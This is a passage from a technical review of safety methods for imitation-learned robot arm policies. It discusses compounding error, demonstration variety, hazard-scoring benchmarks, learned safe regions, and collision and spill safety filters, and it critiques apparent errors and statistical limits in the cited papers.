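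The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not mean that every smooth policy will drift on every task. It also does not apply to policies that are less smooth, use randomness that depends on the state, or commit to several actions at a time. Diffusion policies and policies that output chunks of actions have some of these properties. In a simulation of a particularly difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and that chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further.

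Executing actions in chunks can help because the policy reacts less often. If the robot is naturally stable, a deviation can shrink during a chunk without a bad correction making it worse. However, the policy also responds later when somebody moves the cup. If the robot is naturally unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that recordings alone cannot always prevent deviations from growing exponentially, whatever the learning method.

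Another remedy is DAgger, in which the learned policy runs and a teacher labels the states it reaches with the actions it should have taken. This adds the unfamiliar states to the training data. On a real arm, however, an imperfect policy has to reach those states before the teacher can label them. An engineer would therefore want an estimate of where the policy can run safely before using DAgger on a task involving hot coffee.

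### Do more varied demonstrations solve the problem?

Demonstrations with objects in more places usually help. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on one demonstration of each simulated task. They found that a broader set of demonstrations can make the policy more robust, and that a version fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations performed better under large shifts in position.

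Reinforcement learning from the original range of positions did not fully replace that coverage. On five tasks, it raised success from 38.9% to 88.7% in the usual layout, but when two objects exchanged places, the policy scored 0% both before and after this training. When Kowshik and colleagues gradually widened the range of starting layouts during training, the policy recovered most of the advantage of 50 demonstrations for larger shifts in position. This method needed no further demonstrations, but it required a success signal and many attempts, some of which would fail.

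A policy trained on much more data can still fail often under one kind of change. Fei and colleagues trained a policy on more than 20,000 varied simulated motions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views and from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed object layouts, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting positions of the arm.

Model size alone also seems to matter less than the data. When Singh and Kanjilal tripled the size of RageVLA's action network, its overall LIBERO-PRO score rose only from 0.72 to 0.73.

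Variety in the shape of the path is a different matter. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measured it after shifting, rotating and rescaling each path so that differences in the object's position no longer counted. Their measure is

$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln\sum_j\lambda_j.$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one independent way the paths differ, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of such ways. Spreading the same total variance evenly over four ways instead of one raises $H_G$ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4.

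Luo and colleagues trained diffusion policies on sets of 100 to 1,000 simulated demonstrations. A moderate variety of paths often improved success, but too much reduced it. The best amount of variety was lower with more demonstrations. For π0.5, which had already learned from many other robot motions, success fell more or less steadily as variety increased.

The pattern was similar on a real arm, with 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes was highest at an intermediate level, while success at putting a toy in a basket and at opening a drawer declined as variety increased. The proposed explanation is that the policy confuses or blends incompatible ways of doing the same task, which is most harmful near contact.

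This does not conflict with the benefit of moving objects around, because $H_G$ by design does not account for where the object was. It also fits another result from Simchowitz and colleagues, that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids severe compounding error if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states. In their theorem the teacher has one response to each state, whereas Luo and colleagues' most varied demonstrations contain several responses to nearly the same state.

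A teacher should therefore probably vary the cup's position and the arm's starting position while approaching the cup consistently. Demonstrations of returning from a small deviation would also help if they all return in a similar way, but neither kind of demonstration teaches the policy which paths are dangerous.

### What a success rate leaves out

The position tests above score only whether the robot completed the task. If the robot reaches for a cup that has been moved, they record the same failure whether its gripper closes on nothing or knocks over a vase now standing in the cup's old position.

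Some newer benchmarks measure hazards separately. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to LIBERO and to RoboCasa-365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The checks include whether a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, whether an object other than the target moves by more than 5 mm, and whether a carried object tilts by more than 15°. Each check applies only where it makes sense, so a task that requires tilting a bottle has no tilt limit.

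Over 18,000 runs, 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke at least one limit. Part of this difference comes from the mix of tasks, because the kitchen tasks had both more failures and more violations. But policies with high success rates still often broke limits. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs but stayed within every limit in only 77.6%. The most successful policy on the kitchen tasks succeeded in 81.9% of runs and stayed within the limits in 50.1%.

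These figures depend on the limits. Nudging a neighbouring object by 6 mm may be harmless, while the example cup from earlier would spill at a tilt of 14° and still pass. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how badly a run breaks each limit. For contact force $F$ in newtons, the score is

$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,F-200)}{200}\right).$$

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, and one of 500 newtons scores 1. The simulator can smooth out brief impacts, so the score may underestimate a sharp blow. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, though the test covered only two kinds of hazard.

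The same checks can improve a policy. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of runs that began in the same state, teaching it to prefer the safe run in each pair. Both runs had succeeded, so a success score could not have distinguished them. Averaged over three training attempts, the share of runs within every limit rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Other benchmarks cover different hazards. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 scenes with restrictions such as a maximum contact force and a minimum distance from fragile objects. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks in which the robot shares its workspace with a simulated person. According to Fan and colleagues, LIBERO-Safety counts a run as successful only if it is also safe, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether a failed run was harmless or involved a collision.

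Fan and colleagues kept the original LIBERO layouts, so their results don't show how often a policy becomes dangerous when an object moves. LIBERO-PRO moves objects but does not score hazards. Both build on the same simulated tasks, so researchers could apply Fan and colleagues' safety checks to LIBERO-PRO's shifted and swapped layouts and count how many failures involve a collision, a dropped object or a dangerous tilt.

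## Estimating the region in which a policy may run

Before running an arm, an engineer needs to know whether the policy can run to the end from the current positions of the arm and the cup. A success rate isn't enough to judge this, because it averages over many starts. A safe set is a set of states from which, on the available evidence, the policy can run without failing or leaving the set. Early methods estimated this set from the states in the demonstrations. Two 2026 methods from the University of New Hampshire also use what the policy's camera would see, and one of them learns from simulated failures.

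### Staying where the teacher went

In *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) assume that a careful teacher visits only safe states. Their software estimates the "support" of the demonstrations, the region the teacher might visit. It uses a standard tool, the one-class support vector machine, to fit a function $g(x)$ that is positive where demonstrated states are dense and negative elsewhere. The estimated region can have gaps, so with suitable settings it would leave out the vase between the two wiped patches, which the convex hull included.

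The robot may carry out the policy's command $u$ only if

$$g(x) > \lambda\,\lVert u\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ is the most that $g$ can change per unit of command. If $g$ can fall by at most 0.1 for each centimetre of commanded movement, a robot at $g=0.3$ may move up to 3 cm and a robot at $g=0.05$ only half a centimetre. When the policy asks for more, the arm makes a tiny random movement and checks whether $g$ rose. It then takes a small step in the same direction if so, and in the opposite direction if not. Close to the boundary the permitted steps shrink towards zero, so the arm stops.

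Lee and colleagues prove, under three demanding conditions, that the robot never enters a forbidden state. The robot must start inside the estimated region, it must come to rest after every step, and the region must contain no forbidden states. An engineer can check the first two conditions, but the third holds only if the estimate is right. The proof also treats the boundary as fixed from one step to the next, although the software fits a separate region for each time step.

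In a simulated pushing task, the method reduced collisions by 83% but completed only 65% as many runs as the policy alone. It did better on a surgical robot that followed a line drawn on gauze while a platform shook the gauze. None of the demonstrations included shaking. A collision here meant straying more than 4 mm from the line. Collisions fell from 76% of runs to 12%, and completed runs rose from 24% to 52%. In the remaining 36% of runs, the robot stopped without finishing.

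These states consisted of a few positions and distances. For the pushing task, the team even removed the joint angles, because extra variables greatly increased the number of demonstrations needed. They warn that the method can work poorly with images.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A policy in a familiar state may already be heading toward an unfamiliar one. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020) therefore scores predicted states as well as the current one. It uses one network to imitate the teacher, a second to predict the next state from the current state and action, and a third to remove noise from states. The third network learned only from demonstrated states, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. *SAFARI* runs the first two networks forward to predict a series of states, then averages the third network's error over them.

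If the average passes a threshold, the robot stops. Until then, the software plans a short sequence of actions leading to more familiar states and adds a fifth of the first planned action to the policy's action. This correction helped only slightly in simulation. Average successes in 50 attempts rose from 7.6 to 8.8 for moving a cube and from 3.4 to 5.9 for stacking two cubes. These gains were about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller.

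Looking ahead was more useful for warning of failures. When the software simulated up to ten future steps, it predicted failures about as accurately as before but considerably earlier. However, the warning still depends on how familiar the states are, and the network that predicts them may be unreliable in unfamiliar ones.

### A region where the policy recognises its goal

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) ask whether the policy can still see and recognise what it is reaching for. They define a policy as having an execution guarantee from a set $S$ if it achieves its best achievable success rate when it starts in $S$. If that rate is 60%, the policy can fail 40% of the time and still have the guarantee.

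Here $S$ contains positions and orientations of the robot's hand, which carries the camera. The software gives each of them two scores. The visibility score is

$$\mathrm{FOV}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-c_u)^2+(v-c_v)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $(u,v)$ is the point at which the goal object appears in the image, $(c_u,c_v)$ is the image centre and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. It is zero if the object is outside the image or behind the camera. The recognisability score is

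$$\mathrm{RECOG}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,d_M^2\right),$$

where $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's internal encoding of the view and its encodings of the demonstrated views.

To score a place the hand has never been, the software needs an image from there. It renders one with Gaussian splatting, which uses photographs to build a scene from many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and can then draw the scene from new viewpoints. The software shifts and rotates the demonstrated hand poses to produce candidates, then renders and scores the view from each. Because the arm does not have to move, the software can find where the goal leaves the policy's view without risking a collision.

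The formulas need some repair before use. The combined score is $h=\mathrm{FOV}\times\mathrm{RECOG}$, and $S$ contains every candidate with $h\ge0$. Neither factor can be negative, so this rule accepts every candidate, even one with the camera facing away from the object. Ahmed and colleagues also write that states failing either test get a negative $h$, which suggests that the software subtracts a threshold. The size of the "guaranteed" region would then depend on that threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a pose with a visibility score of 0.8 and a recognition score of 0.6 would be inside $S$ because the product is 0.48. If the visibility score fell to 0.4, the product would be 0.24 and the pose would be outside.

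The recognisability score has a similar problem. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of a dataset from its own mean equals the number of dimensions, here 512. A typical demonstrated view would score about $e^{-256}$, or $10^{-111}$, and any ordinary threshold would exclude the demonstrations themselves, so the software presumably rescales the distance.

### Nagumo's condition

Once $S$ has a proper boundary, the robot needs a way to stay inside it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the basic condition in 1942. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state it for a set where $h(x)\ge0$. A motion that starts in the set never leaves if and only if

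$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\dot x \ge 0 \quad\text{wherever } h(x)=0,$$

provided that $h$ is smooth and its gradient is not zero on the boundary. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, so at the edge the motion must point inwards or run along the edge.

A controller that waited until the edge would have to react abruptly. The usual remedy is to limit how fast the robot may approach. At each moment, the software chooses the command $u$ closest to the policy's command that satisfies

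$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}u \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u$ is the hand's velocity and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose $h$ is the distance to the edge in centimetres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 2 cm from the edge, the hand may approach it at up to 2 cm/s, at 1 cm it may approach at 1 cm/s, and at the edge it may not approach at all.

Ahmed and colleagues print the constraint as $\nabla h^{\top}u\le\alpha h$, which appears to have the wrong sign. Under that rule, a hand 2 cm from the edge could move outwards at 5 cm/s but inwards at no more than 2 cm/s. At the edge it could not move inwards at all. The robot did better with the controller than without it, so the error is probably in the paper rather than the software.

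Even with the right sign, Nagumo's condition proves only that the hand stays in $S$. Ahmed and colleagues also claim that a policy that stays in $S$ will eventually reach the goal. But an arm that freezes 10 cm above a piece of candy, with a perfect view of it, stays in $S$ forever without reaching it. To prove that the policy succeeds, one would need something that shows progress, such as a Lyapunov function.

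### Sorting candy with the recovery controller

The tests used two policies, an ordinary diffusion policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion. A real arm had to pick up a candy and put it in a bin, after 40 demonstrations with a single candy or 45 with others nearby. The success rates with a single candy in training were:

| Condition | Diffusion | Diffusion with recovery | Crossway | Crossway with recovery |
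|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 68% | 85% | 62% | 86% |
| Unseen start, arm disturbed on the way | 50% | 80% | 50% | 82% |
| New distracting objects | 48% | 84% | 52% | 84% |
| Both changes | 45% | 83% | 42% | 84% |

Recovery helped even under the training conditions, so the policies must often have drifted out of the region without outside disturbance. The pattern was similar in a simulated cube-lifting task. With both changes, the diffusion policy's success rate rose from 35% to 89%.

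These are large improvements for a method that doesn't retrain the policy, but the real robot still failed in about one in six runs, including some from starts that the guarantee covers. The scores don't distinguish harmless misses from hazards.

An arm can also spill a cup that is visible and recognised. When building $S$, the software discards poses that are too close to the table or that tilt the gripper too far from straight down. The tilt limit comes from the largest angle in the demonstrations. It might keep a carried cup fairly level, but if the task includes pouring, the demonstrations contain large tilts and the limit would permit them everywhere. The printed recovery controller uses only the two camera scores and neither limit.

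The region is also specific to one goal. Ahmed and colleagues list new goal arrangements and moving targets as open problems, and they do not model whether a grasp is possible. Their results are therefore better evidence about new starting positions of the arm than about a moved cup.

### Learning the worst score ahead

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, add a graspability score, which measures how close the hand is to a pose from which it could grasp the object. They combine the scores as

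$$h(s,a)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,s_i(s,a)-\tau,$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the proposed action, $s_i$ are the three scores and $\tau$ is a threshold. This time $h$ can be negative. A small network chooses the weights $w_i$, because the importance of each score changes during the task. The gripper blocks the camera's view during a grasp, for instance, so low visibility is alarming on the way to a cup but normal at the moment of contact. With equal weights, the software classed none of 152 successful runs as safe. With learned weights it classed all 152 correctly, along with 116 of 118 failures, although these appear to be the same runs that trained the weights.

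A good score now can still lead to a failure later. A second network therefore learns $Q(s,a)$, the worst score that lies ahead if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows its policy:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\bigl(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\bigr).$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines a value in terms of the next step's value. Bellman equations usually add up rewards, but this one keeps the minimum. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. The software makes training labels by starting at the end of a recorded run, with +1 for success or −1 for failure, and working backwards.

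Suppose a run has three steps with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. If it succeeds, the label for step 3 is $\min(0.5,\,0.99\times1)=0.5$. The label for step 2 is $\min(0.2,\,0.99\times0.5)=0.2$. The label for step 1 is $\min(0.6,\,0.99\times0.2)=0.198$, which is determined by the low score at step 2.

| Step | Score $h$ | Label if the run succeeds | Label if the run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.198 | −0.970 |
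| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.980 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.990 |

If the same run fails, all three labels are negative even though every score was positive. If the score at step 2 were −0.3 in a successful run, the label for step 1 would be −0.297. The sum of the three scores would be 0.8, which would not reveal the negative score at step 2.

Failure is possible even when $Q$ is positive. The network learns by minimising squared error, so where similar states led to different outcomes, its prediction tends towards the average label. If nine out of ten such runs succeed with a label of 0.198 and one fails with −0.970, the average is 0.08, which is still positive, so the software would allow an action that fails one time in ten.

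### Five hundred simulated runs per task

Learning $Q$ requires examples of failure, which would be dangerous to collect on a real arm. Ahmed and Begum therefore build a simulated copy of the scene by Gaussian splatting from 100 photographs, which takes about 20 minutes. They run the policy in it about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30° and adding noise. About 40% of these runs fail.

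The real robot executes actions with $Q\ge0$ unchanged. The software adjusts any other action in at most ten small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. An installation would also need a rule for when $Q$ is still negative after ten steps, such as stopping the arm.

This search works only if $Q$ has a clear slope. Training therefore shapes $Q$ like a hill around the actions in successful runs, so that moving uphill leads towards one of those actions. With neither this shaping nor a limit on how abruptly $Q$ may change, the search found a safe action from 20% of unsafe states. The limit alone raised this to 35%, and both together raised it to 100%. A classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe states detected danger almost as well as $Q$, but it was nearly flat across the unsafe region and rarely pointed to a safe action. Disagreement among five copies of the policy detected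 failures little better than chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

In 50 real runs per condition, success rose from 25% to 100% for picking up a candy and from 20% to 100% for putting an object in a bowl. The robot needed fewer than one correction per run on average. Some of the reported figures can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5, but the improvement is far too large for that to matter. With 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

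Ahmed and Begum also limit their claim of assurance to a small region, with objects within 5 cm and 30° of their demonstrated poses, and they show that the method becomes unreliable farther away. On the coffee arm's sheet, every validation position was more than 5 cm from the first demonstration. Ahmed and Begum call their guarantee empirical rather than formal because it depends on how accurate $Q$ is and how closely the real scene matches the simulation. The simulation does not model contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

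It is also unclear how much warning the method gives, because the paper reports 410 milliseconds before failure in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. A hand moving at 20 cm/s travels about 8 cm in the first interval and less than 5 mm in the second, so the difference could determine whether the arm stops in time.

For a robot handling a cup of coffee, an engineer would have to add a score for tilt. But in a weighted sum of scores, an excellent view of the cup could offset a dangerous tilt. *SafeMimic* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by learning a separate safety function for each type of failure and using the worst value among them.

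### What a robot can do outside its region

The simplest response is to refuse to run the policy. Ahmed, Akash and Begum argue that a robot should often do this when nobody can assure the policy's safety, even though refusing lowers the robot's success rate. Refusing before the arm moves is harmless, but stopping partway through a motion can make a liquid slosh, as in Hynninen and Kyrki's emergency stops. A cautious rule can also keep a robot from doing things it does well, as the convex hull would have done with the coffee arm.

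A robot can instead request a demonstration. In *Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, Conkey and Hermans (2019) gave a robot arm a collection of probabilistic movement primitives for grasping an object on a table. For every possible object position, the software computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest primitive, and the robot requests a demonstration at the position where this distance is greatest. Each primitive starts with a default covariance, so the software can compute the distance even after one demonstration. The arm learned to grasp across the table with fewer demonstrations than when it requested them at random positions.

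A demonstration from the most unfamiliar position is not always useful, since that position may lie inside an obstacle or where nobody will ever put a cup. Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020) therefore restrict which demonstrations the software can request in *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*. Their arm had to place a cup inside a box without spilling or colliding. After 11 demonstrations, the software requested new starting postures that were unfamiliar but kept the cup nearly upright and the joints within their limits. They show the requested postures but report no success rates for the real arm afterwards.

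SAFARI decides where to request a demonstration by running its policy until the predicted states become too unfamiliar. In tests on a real arm sliding an object across a table, the robot succeeded in 15 of 25 trials with 50 demonstrations chosen in advance, and in 20 of 25 when it had requested 40 of the 50 itself. The gain is encouraging, but an imperfect policy has to control the arm until the robot makes a request, whereas Conkey and Hermans' robot can choose what to request without moving.

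*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains π0.5 to call a stronger AI model, rather than a person, when it is likely to fail. The software creates training labels by restarting π0.5 many times from a saved simulated state and counting how often it finishes the task. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, the target for calling for help is 0.7. Unlike the sign of $Q$, this number directly estimates the chance of failure.

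Steering back is useful when the arm itself has drifted, and policies often need it. *RoboRecover* (2026) compared policies from normal starts and from the middle of runs that had already gone off course. All of them did worse from the off-course starts, and one fell from 96.83% to 54.00%. But the way back can be dangerous. In a two-dimensional example, Girgin and colleagues added a pull towards the demonstrated region, which made the paths steadier, but they still hit obstacles. The paths avoided the obstacles on average only after ten further demonstrations, at starts the software selected.

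If a cup is 35 cm from where it stood in training, steering the arm back to a familiar pose only returns the hand to where the cup used to be. A robot on wheels can instead move its base until the cup is in a familiar position relative to the arm. *ComManip* (2026) reports that this kind of repositioning raised average success on three tasks from 77.2% to 86.7%.

A robot may also be able to offer a different task. *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) reports simulation tests of a system called SALT. A person asks for an object, and a network predicts whether the policy can lift it without a failed grasp. If it predicts a failure, the software searches for the most similar object that the policy should be able to lift. For example, it might offer a brown bowl to someone who asks for a red one to eat soup from.

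The offer of a substitute is useful only if the prediction behind it is accurate. In the lifting test, about 12% of all runs failed without a warning from the check, and these made up nearly half of the failures. The check was also given exact object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from images. The substitute also has to suit the person. When Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people which objects could replace a red mug for drinking soup, 35% wanted neither of the two bowls on the table.

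## Checking planned motions for collisions and spills

A policy can start from a familiar position and still plan a movement that knocks over a wine glass. A safety filter is separate software that predicts where a proposed motion would lead and blocks or changes it if the result would be hazardous. Collisions are easier to check for than spills because software can calculate where an arm will be. There is no convenient formula for how candy slides out of a soft bag, so filters for spills usually learn from examples.

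### Always having a safe way to stop

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, built a collision filter for policies that plan in chunks. In their arm experiments, the policy proposes 32 actions and the arm performs the first 8 or 16 before the policy plans again. While the arm is still moving, the software prepares the next movement:

1. It predicts where the arm will be when the current actions end, and the policy proposes a plan from there.
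2. It calculates the space the arm would pass through in the part of the plan it is about to perform, and checks that space for obstacles.
3. It searches for a stopping motion that begins where that part ends and also avoids every obstacle.
4. If both checks succeed, the arm performs the actions and the software stores the stopping motion. If either fails, the arm performs the stopping motion stored in the previous round.

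Step 3 ensures that the arm always has a stopping motion that the software has already checked. Without this step, the filter could approve a movement that ends 1 cm from a glass at full speed. Once the arm has stopped, the policy can generate a new plan. In one simulated run, a diffusion policy generated several unsafe plans before it generated one that passed safely through a narrow gap.

A policy outputs separate actions, but the arm could hit something between them. The software therefore uses reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach under stated limits. It divides the plan into short intervals. If a joint starts an interval of length $\delta$ at angle $q_0$ and speed $v$, and its acceleration never exceeds $a$, then

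$$|q(t)-q_0| \le |v|\,\delta+\tfrac12 a\,\delta^2 .$$

If a joint turns at 0.5 radians per second and $a$ is 2 radians per second squared, its angle changes by at most 0.06 radians over 0.1 seconds. A point 50 cm from the joint therefore moves at most 3 cm. With a single one-second interval, the limit would be 75 cm, and the filter would reject almost any motion on a crowded table.

The software then combines the possible angles of all the joints into a volume for each part of the arm. It encloses each joint's arc of motion in a rectangle, which makes the volume slightly too large. This can make the software reject safe motions, but does not make it miss a collision. The printed formula centres the rectangle on the straight line between the ends of the arc, so the rectangle leaves out the arc's middle. The proof describes a rectangle that contains the whole arc, so the formula is probably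 a misprint.

### The price of avoiding collisions

In the main simulated test, an arm picked up a can among other objects and put it in a bin. Jung and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and ACT, another network that predicts chunks of actions. They ran five trained versions of each policy 50 times.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 78% | 58% | 723 |
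| Diffusion with filter | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with filter | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The filtered policies never collided. Without the filter, 27% of the diffusion policy's steps and 35% of ACT's led to a collision, because the policies had learned to push clutter aside. The filter prevented this, so both policies completed fewer tasks. The diffusion policy completed more tasks safely but took almost twice as long, because the filter kept rejecting its plans.

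Jung and colleagues also tried eight settings of each policy. Across these settings, the filter raised the rate of safe completion by as much as 16 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 18. On average, both kinds of policy did better with the filter when the arm performed 8 actions between checks instead of 16.

The gain was much larger in a simulated maze, where the training data deliberately included collisions. Safe completion rose from 15% to 97%, and the average run took 11% longer. The stopping planner succeeded in only 58% of runs when it steered towards the goal without the learned policy, so the policy still contributed to the result.

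On a real arm, the filtered policy carried a bottle past wine glasses and stacked blocks, while the unfiltered policy broke the safety rules. The team does not report how many runs it did, so the test mainly shows that the filter can run on a real robot.

### What the collision filter must know

The guarantee depends on knowing the shape of the robot, the state of its joints, and the shape and position of every obstacle. In the real test, a camera located the obstacles using printed markers, and the software treated the obstacles as stationary boxes. Each plan took about 0.42 seconds to prepare, and a hand moving at 1 m/s would travel about 42 cm in that time.

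The check also depends on the acceleration limit, which Jung and colleagues took from the demonstrations and increased slightly. From a position it wasn't trained on, a policy may accelerate the robot harder than any teacher did. In the example above, doubling the true acceleration would add only 5 mm to the possible movement in each interval, but that could be enough to hit a nearby wine glass. An engineer could remove this doubt by making the motor controller enforce the limit.

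Tracking error is the difference between the planned motion and the arm's actual motion. On the real robot, the software predicted the arm's position from the joint angles the policy requested, with a delay chosen by experiment. If the hand can stray 1 cm from its planned path, the software should enlarge every obstacle by at least 1 cm.

The filter must also predict what the policy will observe at the end of the current movement. This is fairly easy for joint angles and object positions but much harder for camera images, so the method does not directly apply to most of the camera-driven policies described earlier.

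An engineer could add a cup's static tilt limit to the checks, but the fallback would still be a sudden stop, which can spill coffee.

### Predicting a spill before it is visible

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that learns to predict spills from camera images. It uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change $z$. A second network, trained on images that people have labelled, gives $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if candy has spilled.

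When candy is visible on the table, it is too late to act. The software therefore calculates

$$V(z)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. Like $Q$ in TAIL-Safe, $V$ is the worst score ahead, but it assumes that the robot acts as safely as it can instead of following its policy. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts a spill whatever the robot does. This is another form of reachability analysis, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The software solves the equation approximately, by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

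Suppose the bag is still intact and $\ell=1$. Lifting it further leads to a state with $V=-1$, and lowering it leads to one with $V=0.6$. The present value is $\min(1,\,0.6)=0.6$, so a spill is still avoidable. If the policy proposes lifting, the filter lowers the bag instead, because $-1$ is below the threshold, which was 0.3 on the real robot. If, a moment later, both actions led to states with $V=-1$, the present value would also be $-1$, even though no candy had fallen.

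In a simulated task where the arm could knock over blocks, $V$ became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and $\ell$ became negative at step 28, when they had fallen.

For the test on a real robot, the team recorded 1,300 motions with an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 the robot moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled candy. They then trained a policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, which were harmless only because the opening was sealed.

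This policy spilled candy from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs spilled a single candy, and the other spilled 24% of the bag. This is a clear improvement, although 4 spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the software recognised these as bags of candy but predicted that they would move like the familiar Skittles bag.

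### Preventing the spill without stopping the task

The candy filter does nothing until $V$ reaches the threshold, then takes full control. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of switching on the same task in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, with 20 trials from each of three starts. The unfiltered policy spilled candy in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%.

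Their alternative limits how fast the robot may approach danger, like the rule based on Nagumo's condition. It uses a control barrier function, a score $B$ that is positive only in safe states. For a robot that moves in steps, the rule is

$$B(s')\ge \alpha B(s),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. If $\alpha=0.85$ and the score is 0.40, the next score must be at least 0.34. The filter can therefore change part of a movement without cancelling it all.

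As in TAIL-Safe, the score needs a clear slope. A network trained on "safe" and "spilled" labels tends to give nearly the same high score until just before a spill, so most actions look equally good. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* adds a training penalty that makes the score change more smoothly. It also trains on both cautious actions and the task policy's own actions, to make the score more accurate for the actions the filter checks.

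With these changes, the robot succeeded in 80% of 60 trials and stalled in the other 20%. All the stalls came from a start where the policy sometimes chose a bad grasp. The robot never spilled, but with only 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

A world model trained on limited data can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering one of the obstacles. For an action that would take the car into that obstacle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted scene looked familiar, so checking that scene alone would not have revealed the mistake.

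Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H(\text{combined prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If candy bounces unpredictably, every network may predict the same wide range of outcomes, and $u$ is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, $u$ is large. The filter replaces the safety score with

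$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Disagreement above the threshold $\varepsilon$ then counts as a failure, so the robot avoids states that the networks can't predict consistently.

In a simulated task with 1,000 starting layouts, an arm had to remove the middle block from a stack. The unfiltered policy failed in 41% of runs, the original filter reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. Unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. UNISafe also performed better on a real arm when Seo and colleagues replayed 50 motions that had made a Jenga tower collapse.

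UNISafe sets its threshold for flagging a motion as unfamiliar by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to control how often a particular error occurs. Here the examples are familiar motions, so the guarantee limits how often the software flags a familiar motion as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a hazard.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as copies of a policy did in the tests of TAIL-Safe. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and UNISafe did not prevent the car from crashing.

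Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It checks every latent state within some distance of the next prediction and uses the lowest $V$ it finds, increasing that distance after large errors. Suppose $V$ is 0.4 at the predicted state and can fall by 0.1 per unit of distance. The lowest value is then 0.3 within a distance of 1. If larger errors increase the distance to 3, the lowest value is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2 used on their real robot, so the fallback takes over.

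They tested four filters in 480 replays of recorded motions, in which a real arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. UNISafe also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. But in a separate simulated task, UNISafe often left the arm stuck because it treated so many states as unfamiliar.

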